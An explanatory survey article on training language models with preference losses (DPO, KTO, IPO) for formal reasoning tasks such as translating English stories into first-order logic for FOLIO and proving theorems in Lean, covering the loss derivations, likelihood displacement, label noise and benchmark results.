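# Preference-based optimisation for formal and structured reasoning in language models

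## What are formal reasoning tasks, and what was preference training first made for?

Preference-based optimisation, or preference training, trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Each training example is a question with two answers, one better than the other, and the training makes answers like the better one more probable and answers like the worse one less probable. Researchers developed the method for summaries and chat replies, where quality is a matter of human judgement. They have since applied it to formal reasoning tasks, in which the model must write in a language with exact rules and a program, called the checker, can evaluate the result. The checker may be a logic solver, a proof assistant, a compiler or a database engine.

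Much of the research concerns two formal reasoning tasks. In one, the model translates a text into logic so that a solver can draw the conclusion. In the other, it proves a mathematical theorem in a form that a computer can verify.

### A story in first-order logic

First-order logic (FOL) is a formal language for statements about individuals, their properties and their relations. Constants such as robertLewandowski name individuals, and predicates such as Striker(x) or Left(x, y) express properties and relations. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") form larger statements from smaller ones. The quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists") express statements about every individual, or at least one, without naming any.

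Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FOLIO*, paired short English stories with formulas of this kind. One of the stories, which López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix took up as the worked example of *Into The Limits of Logic* (2025), concerns the footballer Robert Lewandowski. It has four premises:

| | English | First-order logic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robert Lewandowski is a striker. | Striker(robertLewandowski) |
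| 2 | Strikers are soccer players. | ∀x (Striker(x) → SoccerPlayer(x)) |
| 3 | Robert Lewandowski left Bayern Munchen. | Left(robertLewandowski, bayernMunchen) |
| 4 | If a player leaves a team they no longer play for that team. | ∀x ∀y (Left(x, y) → ¬PlaysFor(x, y)) |

The premises prove that Lewandowski is a soccer player. Premise 2 holds for every x, so it holds for him: Striker(robertLewandowski) → SoccerPlayer(robertLewandowski). Premise 1 gives the left-hand side, so the right-hand side, SoccerPlayer(robertLewandowski), follows. The proof does not use premises 3 and 4.

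A solver such as the theorem prover Prover9 can do this automatically. It searches for a proof of the conclusion and, separately, a proof of its negation. The verdict depends on which proof it finds, if either. The Lewandowski story has one conclusion for each of the three possible verdicts.

- **True**: the conclusion follows from the premises, as "Robert Lewandowski is a soccer player" does.
- **False**: the negation follows. "Robert Lewandowski plays for Bayern Munchen" gets this verdict, because premise 4, with Lewandowski for x and Bayern for y, combines with premise 3 to give ¬PlaysFor(robertLewandowski, bayernMunchen).
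- **Uncertain**: neither follows. The premises leave it open whether "Robert Lewandowski is a star".
- **Syntax error**: the solver cannot read the formulas at all, for instance because a bracket is missing. Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya (2025), in *LOGICPO*, count any translation that the solver cannot run under this heading.

Uncertain is a definite result about the premises: they settle the matter neither way. (In general a solver may search for ever without finding a proof. Schoelkopf and colleagues chose their stories so that their solver always reaches an answer, given enough time and memory.)

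Verdicts are sensitive to details that a human reader would overlook. In López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix's table, the first premise misspells the name as robertLewadowski. A solver would treat this as a different individual, so no premise would make Robert Lewandowski a striker, and the first conclusion would change from True to Uncertain with no error message. A similar mismatch occurred in FOLIO itself, where one conclusion has roderickstrong but the premises have roderickStrong. According to the records in *FOLIO validation curated*, a corrected release of part of the dataset, the solver Z3 returned Uncertain for that conclusion, although the correct label is True.

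Other cases depend on how literally one reads the English. The fourth Lewandowski premise includes the words "a player" and "a team", but the formula in the table omits both. The curated release therefore replaces it with ∀x ∀y (Player(x) ∧ Team(y) ∧ Left(x, y) → ¬PlaysFor(x, y)). No premise states that Bayern is a team, and Lewandowski is described only as a SoccerPlayer, which is a different predicate from Player. The label for the claim that he plays for Bayern therefore changes from False to Uncertain. Anyone who follows football would keep the old label, but strict logic requires the new one. Both formulas are defensible translations, but a checker that compares verdicts with a single stored label will mark one of them as wrong.

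### A proof in Lean

Theorem proving needs a different kind of checker, a proof assistant. Lean is one of the most widely used. The user states a theorem, which becomes the first goal, and then gives commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. The goals that remain at a given point, together with the facts available for proving them, make up the proof state. Shi, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CuDIP*, illustrate their work with a small theorem about adding three natural numbers in reverse order. One way to prove it is this:

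```
theorem reorder (a b c : Nat) : a + b + c = c + b + a := by
  rw [Nat.add_comm (a + b) c]   -- goal: c + (a + b) = c + b + a
  rw [Nat.add_comm a b]         -- goal: c + (b + a) = c + b + a
  rw [Nat.add_assoc]            -- no goals
```

The text after each double dash is a comment that records the new proof state. The tactic rw ("rewrite") uses a known theorem to replace one expression with an equal one. The first line moves c to the front, using the fact that the order of addition does not matter. The second swaps a and b. The third uses the fact that grouping does not matter, which makes both sides of the equation identical, so Lean closes the goal. "No goals" means that the proof is complete.

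If the second line were rw [Nat.add_comm b c] instead, Lean would stop at that line with a compiler error. The tactic looks for the expression b + c, but the goal contains c + b instead, and the match has to be exact. Leaving out the third line would also produce an error, because one goal would remain unsolved. So besides accepting or rejecting a proof, Lean locates the first step that fails and shows the proof state there.

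Shi and colleagues describe theorem proving as a search through a tree. The theorem is the root, each proof state is a node, and each tactic is a branch between states. A prover built on a language model proposes tactics at a node, and Lean runs them. The search continues until a path reaches "no goals".

### From human judges to checkers

The simplest way to teach a model either task is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training on correct outputs. Given a prompt x and a correct output y made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, SFT adjusts the model to reduce

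−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum falls as the correct tokens become more probable. Wrong outputs have no place in the formula.

Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For a model that translates English stories into logic, the prompt is the story and the answers are two sets of formulas. For a step-by-step prover, the prompt is a proof state and the answers are two tactics. Most of this research uses a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which widens the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected answers, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

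Preference training was first made for tasks that have no checker. López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix trace it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2017, and to its early use in summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. No program can decide whether a summary is good, and people find it easier to pick the better of two summaries than to mark one consistently. Stiennon and colleagues therefore collected these choices and trained a second network, the reward model, to predict them. They then used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to train the summariser to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to a model that follows users' instructions, with SFT on human-written examples as the first stage, and it then became a standard part of building chat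 assistants. The method needed a lot of computing power because it kept several large networks running at once. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns directly from the pairs without a reward model. This made preference training practical for small groups. López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix ran theirs on a single graphics card in about 16 minutes per model.

Researchers kept the vocabulary of preference training when they applied it to formal tasks, which can mislead readers. Shi and colleagues write of aligning theorem provers with "human preferences", but no person compares anything in their procedure. They score a tactic by the share of proof searches that succeed after the prover applies it, and train a model to estimate that score where searching would take too long. In most of this literature, "preferred" means that a checker's results favour one answer over the other.

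### What makes formal tasks suitable

One sentence usually has many acceptable formulas, but SFT on a single reference answer treats that answer as the only target. Another release of FOLIO uses the names IsStriker and LeftTeam where the table above has Striker and Left, which changes every formula in the story but none of the verdicts. The logical form can vary too. One of the models that López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix trained rewrote the fourth premise to say, in effect, that whoever plays for a team has not left it. They grant that this is logically equivalent to the reference but still class it as an incorrect translation. If the purpose is to get the right verdict from a solver, that is too harsh, because two equivalent formulas give the same verdict in every story. Schoelkopf and colleagues also found that people translate the same sentence into formulas that are not equivalent, for example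 when an annotator includes something that the sentence only implies. They had to write rules to keep their own annotators consistent. Under those rules, "John is a bachelor" becomes Bachelor(John), without spelling out what being a bachelor involves.

Running a checker also costs less than paying people. FOLIO took 980 hours of work by annotators trained in logic. Vishwanadha and colleagues started from its roughly 1,000 training examples, had language models produce 30 translations of each, and used Prover9 to label all of the roughly 30,000 results. A translation whose verdict matched FOLIO's label could serve as an SFT example. A matching translation and a failed one for the same story formed a preference pair. Without requiring anyone to read the formulas, this process produced 16,962 SFT examples and 10,000 preference pairs.

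SFT alone would have discarded the failed translations. Vishwanadha and colleagues value them as "hard negatives", meaning wrong answers that are close to the right one. Such near misses are common. When Schoelkopf and colleagues tested GPT-4, about 93% of its translations were free of syntax errors, but the solver's result matched the label only about 64% of the time, even with worked examples in the prompt. Most of the failures were therefore well-formed formulas with the wrong logical consequences. Training on more correct examples may teach a model to avoid these mistakes indirectly, whereas preference training includes the mistakes in the data as rejected answers.

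It matters which model made the mistakes in the preference data. On-policy data are sampled from the model being trained, so they contain the errors that model is prone to make. Shi and colleagues have the current prover propose new candidate tactics in each round of training, so their data stay on-policy as it improves. The data of López-Ponce and Bel-Enguix are partly on-policy, because each model supplies its own rejected answers but the chosen ones are FOLIO's human-written formulas. The 10,000 pairs of Vishwanadha and colleagues come from three fixed models, two from the Llama family and one from Mistral, and they used the same pairs to train others such as Phi-3.5. Those pairs can be reused freely, but they correct some errors that the new model might never have made.

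### Three benchmarks

FOLIO contains 1,430 conclusions, each based on one of 487 sets of premises. Some of the stories were written freely, with random Wikipedia pages for inspiration, and the rest were built on templates that chain syllogisms together. Conclusions most often take four steps of reasoning, and more than a quarter take five or more. Computer science students who knew first-order logic labelled 96% of the test conclusions correctly, compared with 62% for people without that training.

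The labels are less reliable than those figures suggest. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025) cites an earlier finding by Olausson and colleagues that about 11% of the original validation set contains errors. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), the study behind the curated release, corrected 17 validation labels, about 8.4%, that did not agree with the accompanying formulas. In 9.1% of cases, its two annotators disagreed about whether an original formula was correct. The validation set has only about 200 conclusions, so a lead of one or two percentage points on FOLIO is a difference of about two to four conclusions, which is weak evidence that one training method beats another.

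ProofWriter is much larger and uses much simpler language. A program generated its roughly 500,000 examples from a vocabulary of 101 words, in sentences such as "Erin is green" and "All green people are kind". The questions need up to five steps of reasoning. Researchers who train models on FOLIO often test them on a sample of ProofWriter to see whether the skill carries over to a different kind of text.

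MiniF2F tests theorem proving with 488 mathematical statements, many from school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. The statements are already written in the language of Lean and other proof assistants, and the prover has to supply the proof. Because the statement is fixed, an accepted proof shows that the prover has solved the problem. A correct label on FOLIO or ProofWriter is weaker evidence, because there are only three labels and a mistranslated story can still produce the right one.

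## How do the preference losses work when a checker decides which answer is better?

A preference loss turns the judgement that one answer is better than another into a number that training can reduce. DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) are two such losses, though KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. Both come from models of how people choose. A checker's verdicts follow a different pattern, which changes what the losses train a model to do.

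### From a reward to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Every answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), which is higher for better answers. The model π should earn a high reward on average while staying close to the reference model π₀, the frozen copy from before preference training. So training should maximise

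(average reward of π's answers) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over answers sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model.

The model that maximises this expression has a simple form:

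π′(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The model π′ multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove briefly that π′ is the best model. The expression to be maximised equals −β · KL(π ‖ π′) + β · log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is highest, at zero, when π is π′.

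Computing Z(x) is impractical, because it is a sum over every text that the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues avoid it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log(π′(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The link to preference pairs is the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ depend only on the difference between their rewards:

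P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

With equal rewards the choice is a coin toss, and with a lead of 2 the better answer wins about 88% of the time. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the two copies of β · log Z(x) cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains involves only probabilities that a computer can calculate. Write u(y) for log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the amount by which training has changed the log-probability of y. Putting the model in training in the place of π′, and asking it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

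−log σ(β · h), where h = u(y⁺) − u(y⁻).

The gap h measures how much more log-probability the chosen answer has gained, relative to the reference, than the rejected one. At the start the model is identical to its reference, so h is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Each training step pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down, with both pushes weighted by σ(−β · h). This weight is ½ at the start, approaches 1 if the model gets the pair badly wrong, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight can make the model degenerate.

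### What changes without pairs

KTO uses the same quantity u(y), but for one answer at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. The loss for an answer is

λ⁺ · (1 − σ(β · (u(y) − z₀))) if the answer is good,

λ⁻ · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − u(y)))) if it is bad.

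The weights λ⁺ and λ⁻ are normally 1. The reference point z₀ is the divergence KL(π ‖ π₀), which would take too long to compute exactly. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging u over these mismatched pairs, and setting the result to zero if it is negative. So a good answer lowers the loss only to the extent that it gains more than unrelated text does.

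A checker judges one answer at a time, so its verdicts already have the form KTO requires. If a model writes 30 translations of a story and all of them fail, DPO cannot use them because none can serve as the chosen answer in a pair, but KTO can use all 30 as bad examples. If 10 pass and 20 fail, DPO can form 200 pairs, but these contain only the information from the 30 verdicts.

On hard problems, failures will far outnumber passes. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend setting the weights so that the good examples together count for 1 to 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With ten failures for every pass, each pass has 10 to 15 times the weight of a failure. They tested this on chat data by discarding up to 90% of the good examples, and a Llama model with 7 billion parameters still did better than one trained with DPO on the full set.

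The two losses also weight surprising examples differently. KTO gives almost no weight to an answer marked good that has become much less probable, whereas DPO gives nearly full weight to a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin. Ethayarajh and colleagues think KTO's behaviour helps when labels are noisy, but may prevent the model from ever learning examples that are hard but correct. Both points apply to formal data, because FOLIO contains wrong labels, but correct translations that the model assigns low probability are also the kind of example most useful for training it.

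### A verdict that never varies

The Bradley-Terry model describes judges who sometimes disagree. If 88 out of 100 people prefer the first answer, the reward difference that fits best is about 2. If Prover9 checked the same two translations a hundred times, the same one would rank higher every time. No finite reward difference fits such data best, because σ reaches 1 only when its input is infinite.

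Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues worked out that an infinite reward difference in the formula for π′ makes the probability of the rejected answer exactly zero, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for leaving the reference model has no effect. They confirmed this in a toy experiment with three possible answers and one recorded comparison for each pair, where DPO put all the probability on the winning answer at every setting of the penalty. The same problem limits later theory. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds on how well DPO can perform, but its main results assume that no preference is ever certain, which rules out a pass/fail checker.

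How much this matters depends on where the certainty comes from. In human data, it often comes from small samples. If 80% of people prefer an answer and the dataset records only two or three opinions, that answer may well win every time. A checker's certainty is real, and it is fine to give an incorrect formula a probability of zero. The problem is that training no longer controls how far the rest of the model moves to get there. A wrong label also does more damage, because the loss keeps pushing the model in the wrong direction without limit.

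In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes infinite. A larger β makes the weight on a pair shrink sooner as h grows. The weight drops to 1% when h reaches about 46 if β is 0.1, and about 9 if β is 0.5.

The infinite target is also unnecessary, because a checker supplies the reward directly, as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With these rewards, the formula for π′ gives a target gap of 1/β between a correct and an incorrect answer, which is 10 when β is 0.1. DPO does not use these rewards and instead re-estimates the reward difference from the record of wins.

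The remedy that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose, identity preference optimisation (IPO), sets a finite target. Its loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for the gap between the chosen and rejected answers' log-ratios is 5, so the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one should rise to about 150 times its value under the reference model. If the gap exceeds the target, the loss pushes it back down. In the toy experiment, IPO stayed close to the reference model when the penalty was strong.

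*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for giving every pair the same target, however clear or narrow the preference. This objection has little force for a pass/fail checker, since every pair then has the same difference in reward, but it has more force when there are several grades. Suppose a dataset ranks correct translations above well-formed but wrong ones, and those above syntax errors, with equal numbers of all three possible pairings. IPO sets a target gap of 5 for each pairing, but gaps add up, so two steps of 5 would put the correct translation 10 above the syntax error. The best compromise is 3.3 for each single step and 6.7 for the double one. Wills and colleagues show more generally that any loss that gives each answer a single score has such conflicts unless the preferences are consistent around every triangle of answers. Even a clean ranking can fail that test, but pass/fail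 verdicts with a finite target always satisfy it, because the verdict is itself a score.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that reaching a finite target may not reverse the order of the two answers if the reference model strongly favours the rejected one. Suppose a correct formula has a log-probability of −30 and an incorrect one has −22. If training narrows this gap by the target of 5, the incorrect formula is still about 20 times as likely. A checker is most useful for finding confident mistakes like this, and DPO has an advantage on them because its loss has no finite target and keeps pushing the two answers apart.

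### Ties and near-copies

Two correct formulas are tied, however different they look. In the Bradley-Terry model a tie is a probability of ½, which makes the best gap 0, so the trained model should keep the reference model's ratio between the probabilities of the two formulas. The DPO loss cannot represent a tie because it always treats one answer as the winner. Dataset builders can leave tied pairs out, or include each pair in both orders so that the two pushes balance. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) changes the loss instead. The problem does not arise in KTO, which labels both formulas as good.

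Ties are harmful when the data records them as wins. This can happen if the chosen answer is always a human reference and the rejected one is whatever the model wrote. A correct translation that uses IsStriker would then be rejected in favour of one that uses Striker, and DPO would suppress it. Rejecting only answers that the checker marks as wrong prevents this, provided the checker is right.

Formal data also contain many pairs that differ by a single symbol. A common mistake in translating "Strikers are soccer players" is to use "and" where the sentence needs "if … then":

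- chosen: ∀x (Striker(x) → SoccerPlayer(x))
- rejected: ∀x (Striker(x) ∧ SoccerPlayer(x))

The rejected formula means that everything in the world is both a striker and a soccer player. The log-probability of a formula is a sum with one term for each token. The two formulas have the same tokens in the same context up to the connective, so those terms cancel in h, and the DPO loss depends only on the connective and the tokens after it. In KTO the terms don't cancel, so it lowers the probability of every token in a formula marked bad, including the correct ones.

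After the connective, the two formulas have the same tokens again, but the contexts differ by one symbol. DPO trains the model to make "SoccerPlayer(x)" more likely after → and less likely after ∧. A neural network processes the two contexts in nearly the same way, so making the tokens less likely after ∧ can also make them less likely after → in the chosen formula.

### How a chosen answer can lose probability

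The DPO loss depends only on the gap, which can grow while both answers become less likely. Here is an example with β at 0.1:

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after | Change, u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer | −20 | −24 | −4 |
| Rejected answer | −22 | −40 | −18 |

The gap h is −4 − (−18) = 14, so β · h is 1.4 and the loss is −log σ(1.4) = 0.220, down from 0.693 at the start of training. The loss fell even though the chosen answer is now e⁴, or about 55, times less likely than before. The improvement comes entirely from the rejected answer, which became about 66 million times less likely. Razin and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement.

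This is more likely when the two answers are similar. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) says that Pal and colleagues observed that DPO can reduce accuracy when the answers are only a few edits apart, and designed a variant called DPO-Positive in response. It adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer falls below its reference probability. At the lowest penalty weight they used, the change in the table would raise the loss to 1.04 instead of lowering it. The paper's survey of earlier work also mentions that DPO's gradients favour lowering the rejected answer over raising the chosen one. If the two probabilities are treated as separate quantities, the loss is steeper in the rejected one by a factor of the chosen probability divided by the rejected one. That factor is about 7 at the start of the example and almost 9 million at the end. The learning rate, which sets the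 size of each training step, also matters. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that if it is too high, good and bad answers both lose probability, so the problem can occur with KTO too.

IPO does not prevent the chosen answer's probability from falling either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO limits the ratio between the two answers but not how far each one drifts from the reference. In the example, log-probabilities of −24 and −31 would give a gap of exactly 5 and an IPO loss of zero, even though the chosen answer would be 55 times less likely than at the start.

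KTO computes a separate loss for each answer. If z₀ is zero, which Ethayarajh and colleagues consider a fair approximation after SFT on the same good answers, the change in the table lowers the loss on the rejected answer from 0.5 to 0.14 but raises the loss on the chosen one from 0.5 to 0.60. The upward push on the chosen answer's probability is then about twice as strong as the downward push on the rejected one's, and it persists as the rejected answer becomes even less likely. In DPO both pushes share one weight, so they weaken together and the chosen answer can stay at its reduced probability.

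Probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the two answers lose goes to other outputs, and the pair contains no information about those. This may be harmless in a chat, because a good reply has many good paraphrases, but most near neighbours of a correct proof or formula are wrong. The damage depends on where in the text the loss falls. A drop of 4 in log-probability, spread evenly over 40 tokens, makes each token about 10% less likely, and the model may still produce the formula. If the whole drop falls on the connective, a probability of 0.9 at that point becomes 0.016, and the model will nearly always write some other symbol. Low training loss is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a formal task. The log-probability of the chosen answers and the share of new outputs that the checker accepts are worth tracking too.

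### The losses as logical formulas

In *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic*, Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal (2024) offer another way to interpret these losses by translating each one into a formula of propositional logic, which has connectives but no quantifiers. The propositions are about the model rather than the subject of the text. For example, C might stand for "the chosen answer is an acceptable output of the model", and R for the same statement about the rejected answer. The probability of each proposition is the probability that the model gives to the corresponding answer.

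The method first reduces a loss to a ratio of probabilities, then translates the top and bottom of the ratio separately into logical formulas. It needs only three rules: a product becomes "and", a sum becomes "or", and 1 minus a probability becomes "not". To turn a formula back into a probability, the method adds up the probabilities of every combination of true and false that satisfies it.

A loss can then be written as a table. Each row is a possible combination, which may count in favour of the model, against it, both ways or not at all. The loss is −log(F / (F + A)), where F is the total probability of the rows that count in favour and A is the total for those that count against. The table below compares SFT with three preference losses that have no reference model. CPO uses the plain ratio of the chosen to the rejected probability, ORPO uses the ratio of their odds, and unCPO is a new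 loss that Richardson and colleagues derived from the logic.

| Chosen acceptable? | Rejected acceptable? | SFT | CPO | ORPO | unCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | for | both | ignored | for |
| Yes | No | for | for | for | for |
| No | Yes | against | against | against | against |
| No | No | against | ignored | ignored | for |

The three preference losses share the core formula R → C, which means that if the rejected answer is acceptable, the chosen one must be too. They differ only in which rows of its truth table they leave out or count twice. This was hard to see because their equations look quite different.

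The last row explains the fall in probability. R → C is true when neither answer is acceptable, just as "if it rains, the match is off" is true on a dry day when the match goes ahead. CPO ignores this row, so it does not penalise the model for making both answers unlikely. SFT does penalise it, which is the logical reason to add an SFT term to a preference loss. UnCPO rewards it, and when Richardson and colleagues trained a model with unCPO, the probabilities of both answers fell towards zero.

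DPO is CPO with a reference model, which brings in two more propositions: C₀ and R₀, for whether each answer is acceptable to the reference model. Its ratio has C and R₀ on top and R and C₀ below, so the core formula is (C₀ ∧ R) → (R₀ ∧ C). Richardson and colleagues show that this is equivalent to two simpler rules:

- If the reference model accepts the chosen answer and the trained model accepts the rejected one, the trained model must accept the chosen one as well.
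- If the reference model accepts the chosen answer but not the rejected one, the trained model must not accept the rejected one.

Both rules are sensible. The choice of rows is less so, and Richardson and colleagues describe it as hard to justify from first principles. Like CPO, DPO ignores every row in which the trained model accepts neither answer. It also ignores the row in which both models accept the chosen answer and refuse the rejected one, though one would expect that row to count as a success. IPO uses the same formula and rows as DPO and differs only in the function it applies to the ratio, so it can fix the infinite gap and still let the chosen answer lose probability. DPO-Positive also keeps the structure, but repeats the proposition about the chosen answer to give it more weight.

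The translation also shows how few of the possible losses researchers have explored. Each loss in this framework is a pair of logical formulas, and the four propositions that DPO uses allow 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, such pairs. Many are useless, but the rest can be ordered by logical strictness, and a loss with stricter requirements than another never has a lower value. Richardson and colleagues tried four new losses without a reference model on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The best, which counts the first row of the table in favour and ignores the last, won 52% of comparisons with CPO, while UnCPO won 46%. The results varied between types of prompt, so they conjectured that different tasks need different formulas. They tested the losses on chat data with a reward model as the judge, so their results don't establish which formula would suit a checker.

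## Can preference pairs teach a model to translate text into first-order logic?

LogicLLaMA, the first language model specialised in translating text into first-order logic, did not use preference pairs. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models*, built it from LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model they could train on a single graphics card. They wanted a cheap translator that organisations could run on their own machines, without sending private text to GPT-4.

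### One sentence at a time

GPT-4 generated the 34,000 training pairs, each an English sentence and a formula. A program counted the words and phrases already used and prompted GPT-4 to avoid the most common ones. A parser removed formulas with invalid syntax, but nobody systematically checked that the remaining formulas matched their sentences.

LogicLLaMA could translate sentences directly, but it did better at correcting drafts by GPT-3.5. Yang and colleagues trained this skill in two stages. For SFT, they made up to ten random changes to a GPT-4 formula, such as replacing ∧ with ∨ or deleting a term. Undoing the changes in reverse order gave a list of correction steps for the model to imitate. No such list existed for GPT-3.5's real mistakes, so the second stage used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its final formula was close to GPT-4's. Yang and colleagues called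 this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, although a program computed the reward.

The reward combined textual overlap (30%) with a "logical equivalence" score (70%). This score treats each predicate as either true or false and measures how often the two formulas agree across all combinations. For example, Country(x) ∧ InEU(x) → EUCountry(x) and LocatedInEU(y) → EUCountry(y) agree in seven of eight combinations, which gives 0.875. The score ignores quantifiers. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* points out that two formulas that differ only in whether they begin with ∀x or ∃x get a perfect 1. *Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) found that the score was no better than chance at telling a correct formula from one with the wrong quantifier.

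On FOLIO, GPT-3.5 scored 0.767 by this measure when its prompt included five worked examples. Correction after SFT alone lowered the score to 0.730, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.849, just below GPT-4's 0.855. Practice on real mistakes therefore helped much more than imitating repairs of artificial ones. The measure is poor, but it was used for both stages, and the difference between them is large.

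All of this concerned single sentences, but a solver needs formulas that use predicates consistently. A model that is given one sentence at a time has no access to the predicates it used for the others. If one formula has Ash(x) and the next has AshCloud(x), no proof can connect them. A predicate that takes one argument in one formula and two in another causes the same problem.

Vishwanadha and colleagues measured the effect on FOLIO stories. When LogicLLaMA translated the stories sentence by sentence, Prover9 returned the right verdict for only 17% of them and could not run the translations of 61%. With four worked examples, GPT-3.5 got 7% right when it translated each sentence separately and 52% when it translated whole stories.

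### Pairs made from Prover9's verdicts

Vishwanadha and colleagues therefore trained models to translate a whole story at once, using the SFT examples and preference pairs they had sorted by Prover9's results. To get varied right and wrong translations, they sampled from their three models at two temperatures (which control how random the output is), with two, four or eight worked examples in the prompt. Rejected translations either produced the wrong result in Prover9 or contained a syntax error.

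One pair comes from a story about the SAT, an American college admission test. The correct label is True.

| | English, shortened | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The College Board owns the SAT. | ∀x (SAT(x) → CollegeBoardOwns(x)) | ∀x (SAT(x) → CollegeBoard(x)) |
| 2 | The SAT assesses readiness for college. | ∀x (SAT(x) → CollegeReady(x)) | ∀x (SAT(x) → CollegeReady(x)) |
| 3 | The SAT was originally not aligned with school curricula. | ∀x (SAT(x) ∧ ¬Aligned(x)) | ∀x (SAT(x) ∧ ¬AlignedWithHighSchool(x)) |
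| 4 | The 2016 version reflects them more closely. | ∀x (SAT(x) ∧ IntroducedIn2016(x) → Aligned(x)) | ∀x (SAT2016(x) → AlignedWithHighSchool(x)) |
| Conclusion | Since 2016 the SAT has been better aligned. | ∀x (IntroducedIn2016(x) → Aligned(x)) | ∀x (Since2016(x) ∧ AlignedWithHighSchool(x)) |
| Verdict | | True | False |

The rejected translation has two faults that affect the verdict. Its conclusion uses ∧ where it needs →, so it means that everything dates from 2016 or later and is aligned with school curricula. Premise 3 contradicts that, so the verdict is False. Correcting the connective alone would make the verdict Uncertain, because premise 4 uses the name SAT2016 where the conclusion uses Since2016. Making the names match as well would make it True.

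The chosen translation is also wrong. Its third premise means that everything is an SAT and nothing is aligned with school curricula, and Prover9 returns True only because of this mistake. If the premise used → instead of ∧, the result would be Uncertain. The rejected translation has the same mistake, so preference training gives the model no signal to remove it, and SFT on the chosen translation reinforces it.

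The check is weakest for stories labelled Uncertain, because almost any broken translation leaves the conclusion unproved. These stories make up 33% of the 1,004 original FOLIO examples but 52% of the SFT data. On average, the SFT set contains about 27 translations of each Uncertain example and 11 to 13 of each True or False one. The preference data are better balanced, with 36% Uncertain.

### Results on FOLIO

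Vishwanadha and colleagues trained four models on the SFT data and then trained them further with either DPO or KTO. They tested each model on 204 FOLIO validation examples, with ten translations per example. In the table, the first number is the percentage of translations with the correct verdict and the second is the percentage with syntax errors. The remaining translations ran but gave a wrong verdict. The untrained models had two worked examples in the prompt.

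| Model | Untrained | SFT | SFT + DPO | SFT + KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 10.29 / 49.50 | 49.71 / 15.49 | 34.95 / 43.82 | 50.93 / 19.26 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini (4B) | 6.37 / 78.43 | 58.43 / 10.49 | 61.13 / 7.79 | 61.52 / 9.07 |
| Llama-3 8B | 50.15 / 21.86 | 54.26 / 11.47 | 50.98 / 19.51 | 55.15 / 13.87 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 60.78 / 9.80 | 57.84 / 13.19 | 68.82 / 4.56 | 70.20 / 4.56 |

SFT produced nearly all of the improvement in the two smallest models. Before training, most of Phi's translations would not run. Adding KTO improved every model, but Llama and Gemma each gained only about one percentage point, or two to three stories. Phi gained three points and Qwen gained twelve.

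Preference training raised Qwen's score by twelve points, but SFT had first lowered it. The SFT examples came from Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen was already better at the task than Llama-3 8B, so learning to imitate these models may have hurt its performance. SFT and preference training together improved Qwen by 9.4 points. All the preference training followed SFT, so the experiment can't show how much of the twelve-point gain only repaired the damage from SFT.

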